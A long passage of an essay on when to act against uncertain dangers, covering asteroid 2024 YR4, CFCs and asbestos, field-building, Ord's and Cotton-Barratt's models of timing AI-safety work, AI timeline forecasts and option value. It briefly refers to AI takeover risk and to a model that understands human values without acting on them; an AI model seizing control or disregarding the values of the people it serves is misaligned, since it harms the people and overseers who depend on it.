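At the end of January 2025, a month after the discovery of the asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 1.3%. This was above the 1% threshold for a formal UN notice. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, the UN then sent its member states the first such notice since it adopted its resolution on the subject in 2015. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a UN-endorsed forum of space agencies, met on 31 January and decided it was too early to act. On 5 February, when the chance was 1.6%, the group still thought it was too early to make specific recommendations for missions. It planned to reassess the threat around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view, or sooner if the threat grew.

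The chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after that and 0.004% within a week, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

Astronomers had expected something like this, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains why. They know only a range of places where the asteroid might be on the day. If the range is 100 times as wide as the Earth and the Earth is inside it, the chance of an impact is roughly 1%. If new observations shrink the range to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. If the range then shrinks enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to zero. It is therefore normal for the probability to rise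 before astronomers rule out an impact. In January, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had forecast that the chance might reach a couple of tens of percent by the end of the observing season, but would more likely fall below 1%.

Waiting was the right decision even on what the agencies knew at the time. Good evidence was due within weeks and cost almost nothing extra, while the impact was nearly eight years away. If an impactor needed five years to build and fly, then by the approximation, a delay from early February to early May would have increased the necessary push by about a tenth. Evacuation would still have been possible if deflection had failed, and the National Academies committee judged that evacuation is often the most cost-effective way to save lives from an asteroid this small.

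A longer wait would have been much riskier. If the chance had still been 3% when the asteroid faded in spring 2025, the next ground-based observations would have come only four and a half years before the possible impact. *2024 YR4* (2026), discussing the possible impact on the Moon, judged that observations in 2028 would come too late to prepare a deflection mission. Barbee and colleagues' plans for late launches suggest this was too pessimistic, but most of the better options would have been gone by then. De Wit and colleagues expect more cases like this, because new surveys will find many small asteroids that fade before astronomers can determine their orbits precisely.

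The agencies had time to wait partly because they had organised in advance. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) points out that astronomers were far less prepared in 2004, when Apophis briefly reached an almost 3% chance of impact. The UN endorsed the advisory group in 2013, so by 2025 the group had members, thresholds and a routine for meetings. Agreeing on a mission might have taken much longer. In 2015, Harris and colleagues found no international agreement on who would act, who would pay or who would take responsibility for a failure. They worried that politicians told of a 5% chance of impact in 15 years would wait for the probability to rise and lose the time they needed to prepare.

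### Ozone and asbestos

The protection of the ozone layer is the standard example of a successful response to an early warning. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987.

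Most of the world waited for measurements and then moved quickly, but the treaty came quickly because others had already done much of the work. Chemists had spent eleven years on the theory, and diplomats had finished a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, two months before the news of the ozone hole. This history therefore gives the critics of early action less support than it first seems to. Governments also signed before the cause of the hole was certain, two weeks before the first results from research aircraft tied it to chlorine.

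The treaty also accounted for only part of the lead time. It required CFC production to fall by half, and later amendments required a phase-out by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 elsewhere. Enforcement is still necessary. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that it would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Even so, the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) quotes a UN estimate that the action since 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

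Luck played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine in these gases. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought the hole would then have been worldwide by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

Asbestos had a much longer warning and a much worse response. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces when the first warnings about a number of hazards came and what people did about them. Its chapter on asbestos, by Gee and Greenberg, begins in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later, a London doctor saw a 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked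 the story, and the inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases.

In 1930, a British government study of 363 asbestos workers found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and in none of those with less than four. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process and left out the people who installed asbestos in buildings. The authorities brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998.

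| | CFCs | Asbestos in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1974 | 1898 |
| Strong evidence of harm | 1985 | 1930 (asbestosis), 1964 (mesothelioma) |
| First controls | 1978 (US spray cans) | 1931 |
| Ban or phase-out | 1996 in richer countries, 2010 elsewhere | 1999 |
| End of the harm | About 2040 to 2066 | Decades after the ban |

Part of the delay came from how slowly the diseases develop. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes in asbestos dust, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. Factories gradually became less dusty, so companies could always say that the sick had worked under the old conditions and that the new ones were safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". More money for research could not have removed it, but the health surveys that Deane thought necessary would have started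 the observation period earlier.

But technology explains little of the delay after 1964. Manufacturers had substitutes for most uses by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. Asbestos was cheap because its price left out the cost of the illness it caused, and the industry's cartels held the substitutes back. CFCs were easier to deal with because a few chemical companies made most of them and could sell the replacements, and because the damage threatened everyone.

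Counting the whole century from 1898 is a little unfair, because we can pick out Deane's report from the other warnings of its time only with hindsight. The agency's first volume also concentrated on hazards that turned out to be real, and only the 2013 volume examined false alarms, which a later section discusses. A Dutch estimate avoids the hindsight problem by starting after experts had accepted the evidence. By that estimate, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, so it may be too high, but even half that number would be a terrible loss from 28 years of delay.

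The gap between strong evidence and a decision was a little over two years for CFCs and 34 years for asbestos and mesothelioma in Britain.

### Building a field before anyone needs it

In a 2015 essay for 80,000 Hours on catastrophic risks, Robert Wiblin argued that the slowest parts of a response are people and institutions. He agreed that an hour of work is probably worth more as the critical moment approaches. He thought people in the 1920s could have built the capacity to respond to nuclear weapons, even though they could have done little about the weapons directly. It takes decades to become an expert in security policy, earn the trust of officials, improve relations between countries, or build organisations that work well. He imagined a memo arriving in 2050 saying that smarter-than-human AI was five years away, which would be too little time to do any of these things.

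Hanson gave the opposing view in his interview with AI Impacts. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Founding a field to study nuclear war then would have been absurd. He said that people should build a field just before they need it, and that anyone who wants to start now has to show that building the field would take about as long as the time left until it is needed.

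Wiblin could accept that rule. The first nuclear weapons came in 1945, so if a field takes 30 years to build, people starting in the year 1000 would have had about 30 times as long as they needed. People starting in the 1920s would have been about on time. The two men disagree about how far away the danger is. Hanson's example seems decisive only because he chose a date more than nine centuries too early.

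His example raises a real difficulty, because nobody in the 1920s knew that it was the right time to start preparing. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb, and before that discovery nobody had a reason to train experts in nuclear arms control. Work that is useful against many dangers, such as better diplomacy or better forecasting inside governments, does not need such a specific prediction. Wiblin's list consists largely of such work, so Hanson's objection applies less to it than to a plan to found one specialised field.

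Hanson's own rule now supports starting early on AI. If human-level AI were still a century away, people could wait to start a field that takes 30 years to build. But if current forecasts are roughly right, a field begun in 2015 would mature about when people need it or somewhat late, and one begun today would probably mature too late to serve much of its purpose.

Critics can also question whether building capacity takes decades, because people work much faster in an emergency. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years. In 2020, companies went from the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus to an authorised vaccine in eleven months. These cases show that enough money and urgency can greatly shorten construction, testing and approval. But an emergency programme can hire experts quickly only if they already exist. Both projects relied on scientists with years of training,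 and the vaccine makers used methods that researchers had developed on earlier coronaviruses.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People can also run out of time because the technology becomes harder to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, few people depend on the technology and its makers can still redesign it cheaply, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs, laws and habits have developed around it, and change is slow and expensive.

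Early action may fail because people aim it at the wrong thing, which lowers *e* in the timing test. Late action may fail because the technology is already entrenched, which lowers *l*. The dilemma supports early action only where entrenchment grows faster than knowledge does.

The main criticism of Collingridge's argument is that it assumes ignorance and entrenchment are fixed, when people can influence both. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, questioned its assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and noted that Collingridge himself did not consider the dilemma hopeless. He recommended technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes.

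The two histories mostly support the critics, because useful knowledge came early in both. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs from chemistry before anyone had measured any damage, and Deane recognized the danger of asbestos with little more than a microscope and a visit to a factory. Entrenchment also proved reversible for CFCs, which were in refrigerators all over the world in 1985. Richer countries stopped making them for most uses within eleven years. Asbestos fits the dilemma better, because a ban stops new uses but leaves the old material in the walls, and owners have to pay for its safe removal when they demolish the building.

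## What to do first when the deadline is unknown

Molina, Rowland and Deane could recognise a danger early because CFCs and asbestos were already in use. Nobody can examine a technology that does not exist yet, and people who worry about one do not know whether they have five years or fifty. Work that suits one deadline may be nearly useless for the other.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). One effect favours working later and four favour working sooner.

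### Ord's five effects

Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting. Ord uses the term to mean that we know less about what will help when a threat is further off. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not knowing this, but she would have achieved more by waiting. In the timing test, nearsightedness lowers *e*, the chance that early action works.

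Course setting means checking whether a group is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if it isn't. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs people who could work on several. Each year of delay leaves more people with the wrong training, so an early correction prevents more misdirected training than a late one.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that take little effort to keep up, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Someone who earns a degree at 25 can use it for forty years, compared with perhaps five if they earn it at 60. Ord thought that reducing the chance of collapse was an especially important kind of self-improvement for an organisation.

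Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 24 years. Recruitment can multiply effort much faster for a while. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting might well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected the returns to level off once the people most inclined to join had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart.

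The last effect is serial depth, the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. This sequence sets the lead time. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the other four. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

To show how much timing might matter, Ord guessed that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He concluded that people should first build resources they can use on whatever turns out to matter, such as money, advocates and political influence, and leave most research on particular risks to later decades. Wiblin reached much the same conclusion, arguing for building capacity because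 it takes a long time to train people and build institutions.

The "tenth" is a strong assumption with no data behind it. Suppose research is worth 1 if done close to the danger and 0.1 if done now. Waiting is then better unless the chance of running out of time is above 90%. If research done now is worth 0.5, waiting is better only if that chance is below 50%.

The discount on research done now also cannot be the same for every deadline. If the danger is five years away, a researcher who starts today is already fairly close to it and can see roughly what form it will take. Nearsightedness is therefore weakest when early work is most urgent.

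Ord allowed for some early research on specific risks. It can show whether a risk is credible, win the subject academic respect, or give supporters something concrete to fund. He counted all of these benefits as course setting or growth, so in his view the research fit the general rule. But this makes the rule hard to apply, because people could justify almost any early research project by saying it helps build the field.

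### Why a near deadline deserves extra work

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a separate reason for doing specific research early. Nobody knows when the danger will come, and more people will probably work on it as time passes. If it comes soon, only the people already working on it can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort than if it comes late, when thousands may have worked on it. Ord added a note to his essay accepting the point and saying that the effect can be large.

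The argument depends on diminishing returns: an extra year of research adds less when people have already done a lot. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it is equally likely to take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years. Each tenfold increase in total effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so the chance rises roughly with the logarithm of the total. The value of one more researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total already done, which makes it worth ten times as much after 100 researcher-years as after 1,000.

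Cotton-Barratt applied this to safety research for two cases. In the "soon" case, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the "later" case, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. His first model compares the direct value of a little extra work on each:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon).

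Relevance corrects for nearsightedness and measures how well people can aim today's work at each case. Total work is everything anyone will do on the problem before the deadline. The total-work ratio is inverted, unlike the other two, because an extra year is less valuable when the total is larger.

For the inputs, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for their guesses. The last row of the table is for his second model.

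| Ratio | Number of guesses | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the deadline, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as later AI, but an extra year of work on early AI came out about three times as valuable as one on later AI, because so few people would have time to contribute.

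The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model, at the other extreme, assumes that work leads to more work, so that the total grows exponentially. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the expected size of the future effort doesn't affect the comparison. Only the probabilities and the percentage that an extra year adds to the work already done matter. The researchers thought people had done three times as much work on the later case, so an extra year adds three times as large a percentage to the work on the soon case. The value of work on the soon case relative to the later case is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and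 a half times as valuable.

The two models differ on what a large future effort means for someone working today. In the first, future researchers will come anyway and make today's contribution less important, whereas in the second, today's work is part of the reason they come. Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose two extremes and expected the truth to lie between them. He thought unlimited exponential growth was probably unrealistic and that this assumption favoured the later case.

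The second model also leaves out relevance, presumably because most of the benefit comes from future work that people will be able to aim better. Including the factor of 1.5 would bring the result to 0.99, almost exactly even.

The inputs are too weak to settle the matter. The first model gives 0.12 if every guess takes its lowest value and 153 if every guess takes its highest. Probably no single researcher gave all the lowest or all the highest answers, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The second model's result is even closer to the threshold between the two cases. It favours the soon case once the ratio of probabilities passes one third, which is a 25% chance of early AI among the two cases, and the researchers' median implies 18%.

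Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that the result depends heavily on the assumption that success rises with the logarithm of effort. If success rose with the square root of effort instead, the factor of 10 in the first model would shrink to about 3.2, and the result would fall from 3.3 to 1.04. With no diminishing returns, the result would be 0.33, so work on the later case would be three times as valuable.

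He concluded that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. He also thought that work on the later case should aim mainly to attract more people, and that the models "weakly suggest" doing more for the soon case than people were doing in 2015.

### Why a mixture does well

Diminishing returns are also a reason for a field to divide its effort. Suppose each of ten people can either do research from the start or spend the first ten years recruiting. If all ten recruit, the group has 40 researchers from year ten. If seven recruit and three do research, it has 31. The table gives the researcher-years of work finished by the deadline.

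| Deadline | All do research | All recruit first | Seven recruit, three do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 years | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 years | 150 | 200 | 185 |
| 25 years | 250 | 600 | 495 |
| 35 years | 350 | 1,000 | 805 |

Recruiting first produces the most research if the deadline is more than about 13 years away, but none if it is ten years away or less. With a 35-year deadline, the mixed plan produces about a fifth less research than recruiting first. If each tenfold increase in research adds the same amount to the chance of success, losing a fifth lowers that chance very little, while having 30 researcher-years instead of none could raise it a great deal. The best split depends on how likely early deadlines are and how well recruitment works, but a field that can't rule out an early deadline should rarely assign everyone to recruitment.

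People differ in what they can do quickly, which is another reason to divide the work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, updates the comparison for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. As in Cotton-Barratt's first model, fewer people are working on the problem if the date is early. A later date leaves more time for resources to grow and for people to understand what they are doing. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

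The Forethought note adds a factor that Cotton-Barratt left out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is likely to go well. Two of the group's researchers estimated that the future after a 2035 transition would be worth 29% or 54% more than after a 2027 one, assuming no takeover in either case. By those estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

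Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that requirement, so the note suggests that they aim at early dates. Donors should aim closer to 2035, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. The two researchers admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The advice to match the work to the person depends less on their exact figures, since reassigning a trained researcher is clearly faster than setting up an organisation.

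### Hedging without betting on one date

Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), where he put the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He defined transformative AI loosely as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that was doubling the pace of science and technology. He gave such a wide range because well-informed experts still disagree and most of them are very uncertain themselves.

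Even forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all mental tasks, had a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord read it as a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A plan that assumed the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

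Ord argues that waiting for this uncertainty to clear up will not work, because it is very unlikely to clear up "until the events are upon us", when there will be time only for hurried and clumsy responses. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year and carries on as if it won't.

Forecasts from 2026 partly support him, including the reversal that Wiblin described. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Anyone who planned around these medians would have had to keep changing the plan.

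But some of the uncertainty seems to be clearing up. By the summer, according to Ord, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from nine months to 14 years. The late end was at least a decade earlier than it had been in the spring. It was still nearly 20 times as far away as the early end, but a limit of about 2040 is much more useful for planning than one beyond 2050. This is one forecaster's opinion, and he may be wrong, but it suggests that people can learn something about the date before the events arrive, even if they can't learn the year.

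Ord advises hedging against an early date without betting on it. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. Betting means planning as if the early date were certain and neglecting what could be done with more time. He thinks governments and most of society hedge far too little, while some people who already work on AI risk may be betting.

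Ord uses a simple calculation to defend slow projects. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A five-year project is still the better choice if its full value is more than 1.25 times that of a quick one, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Founding an organisation or a research field can easily exceed that threshold. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined since.

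The 20% discount is probably too small for many projects because it treats every scenario as equally important. Forethought accepts that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if AI comes early. If early scenarios contain twice as much preventable harm as later ones, a 20% chance of early arrival accounts for a third of the expected harm, and the slow project has to achieve 1.5 times as much as the quick one to match it. Ord adds that direct work counts for more now because so few people are doing it. If that makes quick work three times as valuable, the slow project has to achieve 4.5 times as much. A slow project that achieves ten times as much is still the better choice, but three times as much is no longer enough.

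All of Ord's examples succeeded, including his book *The Precipice* and the field of AI governance, so it is hard to tell from them how often slow projects achieve ten times as much. Founders of failed organisations would give a less encouraging picture. Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once he accounts for the uncertain deadline.

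In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the summer of 2026, he kept the 2038 median, the 20% chance within five years and the view that about half of the slower plans should give way to quicker ones. He also said more firmly that giving too little attention to early dates is the bigger mistake. The interview came before most of the year's mathematical results, so his dates may have changed since.

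Slow research may also be worth doing even if the deadline arrives before anyone finishes it. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research programme to AI systems able to continue it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement of what to study. This would require a period when AI can do good safety research and people can still trust it to do so. But better research tools also strengthen the case for waiting, as Ord noted in 2014, because work that takes a person years now may take a machine days later.

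### How the advice of 2014 looks now

Ord based his original advice on a survey of 174 AI experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he planned for 25 to 35 years before most of the risk arrived. These dates were far earlier than Hanson's and fairly close to Ord's own median today, though his is for a more demanding milestone. But 12 of those years have passed, and many forecasters think much less time remains than Ord does.

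Ord recommended spending about a decade building capacity, then doing more of the specific research in the decades after. The first part of this advice has worked fairly well. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, Ord had to ask what the term meant. Ten years later the field had hundreds of practitioners, and many governments wanted their advice. If its founders had waited for clear evidence of danger, few of those people would have been ready in 2026.

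The rest of the timetable would be risky to follow now. Ord expected career advice to move over several decades from building a movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Someone who used the 2020s to gather flexible resources could easily be too late for the technical work. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period runs until 2035, and in 2015 his colleagues thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive in that period as in the following 50 years. If they had thought the two periods equally likely, as a reasonable person might today, his models would have given figures of 15 and 3, both in favour of the soon case.

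That makes the hedge look wise in hindsight, although it would have been reasonable even if progress had stalled. It does not show that the specific research people did in 2015 was useful. Cotton-Barratt gave the "value-loading problem", or how to get human values into a machine, as one example of work suited to an early deadline. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled that few people had foreseen that language models would learn a great deal about human values from training on millions of pages in which people judge one another. Part of the problem remains, because a model can understand those values without acting on them. But a researcher who spent 2015 working out how to write human values into a program by hand would have been nearsighted in the way Ord described.

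Nearsightedness can affect restrictions as well as research. Ord told 80,000 Hours that about 15 years earlier he had wondered whether there should be a moratorium on AI systems that improve themselves. Hardly anyone would have discussed banning something that nobody could do yet, and he found that such ideas are hard to get started "when you're too early". He now lists an international treaty against superintelligence among the slow projects that may be worth starting, because building support will take years and people may not feel the danger until AI is much more capable.

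## How irreversibility and learning change the best time to act

Many choices are hard to reverse, unlike a campaign for a treaty, which can stop at any time if its supporters find out they were wrong. When a choice is hard to reverse, the best time to act depends on whether better knowledge is coming. Two papers from 1974, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open can be valuable in itself. Both supporters and critics of early action can use this result, because both harms and precautions can take away choices.

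### The valley and the dam

The usual example is a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Suppose the dam would provide a net benefit of 10 per decade, and the planner looks two decades ahead. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 2 or 16 per decade, and people will find out which at the end of the first decade.

| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
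| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never build | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Wait, then decide | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Waiting a decade is better than building the dam at once, even though the dam is worth 10 a decade and the valley only 9 on average. The planner can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 16, or build the dam and get 10 if the valley turns out to be worth 2. The second decade is therefore worth 13 on average, which is 4 more than if the planner never built. This gain from being free to decide later is the option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation treats a certain 9 as equal to an even chance of 2 or 16.

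The argument for waiting requires both irreversibility and learning. If nobody will learn anything, waiting a decade and then building gives only 19, so the planner should build now. If the planner could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, building now would give 10 and then 13, or 23 in total, so again there would be no reason to wait.

In *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, Ha-Duong (1998) states the 1974 result in general terms: ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of later information, which biases it against preserving the environment even if nobody is risk averse. Later economists extended the result into a rule that people who expect better information should make more flexible choices.

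"Irreversible" can mean two different things, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2008. It can mean that people lose flexibility, as the planner does by building the dam. Or it can mean that they lose something unique, such as a species or an ancient forest, which no amount of money could replace. (In a trivial sense every loss is irreversible, since nobody can go back in time.)

Irreversible harm is greater when the thing lost is unique, which strengthens the case for preventing it whether or not anyone expects to learn more. Lost flexibility, by contrast, is a reason to delay an irreversible step only if people may learn something in the meantime that would change their minds. Losing flexibility can be expensive even when nothing unique is involved, as when a firm signs a twenty-year lease on an office it may outgrow.

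### Precautions can be irreversible too

Building the dam would permanently flood the valley and use up money that couldn't be recovered, and both losses are reasons to wait. Ha-Duong points out that with climate change, the two kinds of irreversibility favour opposite choices, because protecting the climate takes investment and carrying on as before harms it. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a century or more, so each decade of delay makes lower concentrations harder to reach. But a country that replaces its coal power stations early can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small.

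The economist Charles Kolstad made this objection in 1996. Gollier and colleagues quote his remark that someone who invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. In his model, this was enough to make a precautionary policy the wrong choice. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described the same effect for businesses in a 1994 book on investment. A company that is unsure about future demand may do best to delay building a factory, even if it expects a profit, because it could not sell the factory for what it cost.

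Both waiting and acting early therefore have option value, and calling a harm irreversible doesn't settle when to act. The best time depends on how much of the harm, and how much of the precaution's cost, people could recover. In the timing test, if the risk isn't real, early action wastes only the part of the precaution's cost that people can't recover. In the earlier example where late action works nine times in ten, the threshold for acting early was 50%. If, after a false alarm, people could recover 8 of the 10 that the precaution cost, the threshold would fall to 17%.

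### Measuring both in a climate model

By the late 1990s, economists had built several models of climate policy under uncertainty, with conflicting results. Ha-Duong's review of them includes William Nordhaus's finding that uncertainty raised the best level of emission cuts by about half. Leaving catastrophes aside, Kolstad concluded that irreversible investment mattered more than irreversible warming. Alistair and David Ulph agreed that the prospect of better information should usually lead to smaller cuts now. Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg found that this prospect made hardly any difference over the next 20 to 40 years.

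Ha-Duong tried to weigh the two kinds of irreversibility against each other in a single model with two decisions. Policymakers first choose whether to start cutting carbon dioxide emissions at once or stay close to the usual path for two decades. In 2020, they choose whether to stabilise the concentration at 450 or 550 parts per million. Climate damage is either low or, with a 10% chance, 7.8 times as high. Ha-Duong solved the model once for policymakers who expect to learn nothing before 2020 and once for policymakers who know they will learn the true damage by then.

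In the central case, early cuts cost more than delay by 0.51% of 1990 world output when policymakers expected to learn nothing, and by 0.26% when they expected to learn. The option value of early cuts was therefore 0.25% of world output, about $50 billion, or half of their opportunity cost (what the world gives up by cutting early instead of delaying). Early cuts have this value because they keep the lower ceiling affordable if damage turns out to be high.

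Ha-Duong repeated the calculation with nine other sets of assumptions. The environmental irreversibility was the stronger of the two in six of the ten cases, including the central one. The option value was about half the opportunity cost in the central case but ranged from 3% to 70% across all ten, and it was never large enough to change the first decision. This is partly because the model offers only two paths. A planner who could choose any level of cuts might well cut somewhat more when the extra cost falls by half.

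The prospect of learning always helped whichever choice looked more expensive at first, because people who can correct their course in 2020 lose less by starting on the wrong one. That choice was early cuts in six cases and delay in the other four. "Six out of ten" therefore mainly reflects the assumptions Ha-Duong picked, and shouldn't be read as a 60% chance that precaution wins.

The model also shows that information has no value when it wouldn't change the decision. With a discount rate of 3% a year instead of 4%, policymakers who had cut emissions early would choose the lower ceiling whatever they learned about the damage, so the information was worth nothing to them. For those who had delayed, it was worth more than 9% of a year's world output, because it would determine which ceiling they chose. Someone who proposes to wait for evidence should therefore be able to name a result that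 would change the decision.

### Why expecting to learn can reduce precaution

Building a dam is a single step, but many suspected harms come from substances that accumulate, such as carbon dioxide in the air or asbestos dust in the lungs. If a government expects research to show within ten years how toxic such a substance is, should people use less of it now than they would if no research were coming, or more?

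Gollier and colleagues compared two economies that face the same risk today, one of which expects better scientific information. In both, people consume a good in two periods. The good may prove toxic, and if it does, most of what they consume in the first period would still be doing harm in the second. Expecting to learn more has two opposite effects on how much they should consume in the first period.

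The first is a wealth effect. Better knowledge will let people use the substance freely if it is fairly safe and cut back if it isn't, so on average they will be better off later. People who expect to be better off have less reason to make sacrifices today.

The precautionary effect works the other way. People who plan to react to the research don't yet know how they will react, so their future becomes more variable. Many people prepare for a more variable future by keeping something in reserve, which here means consuming less of the substance now.

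Which effect wins depends on two features of people's preferences. Let *v(c)* be the value, or utility, that people get from an amount *c* of consumption after subtracting any damage. Its first derivative *v′* is the value of a little more consumption, and the second and third derivatives, *v″* and *v‴*, describe how that value changes as people get richer. Absolute risk aversion is

A = −v″/v′,

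which measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence is

P = −v‴/v″,

which measures how strongly they respond to a risky future by saving.

Suppose someone earns £100 this year and has logarithmic utility, so an extra pound is worth half as much to them when they are twice as rich. Ignoring interest and impatience, they save nothing if they are sure to earn £100 next year, but about £11 if they have equal chances of earning £50 or £150. Their average income next year is the same in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from prudence.

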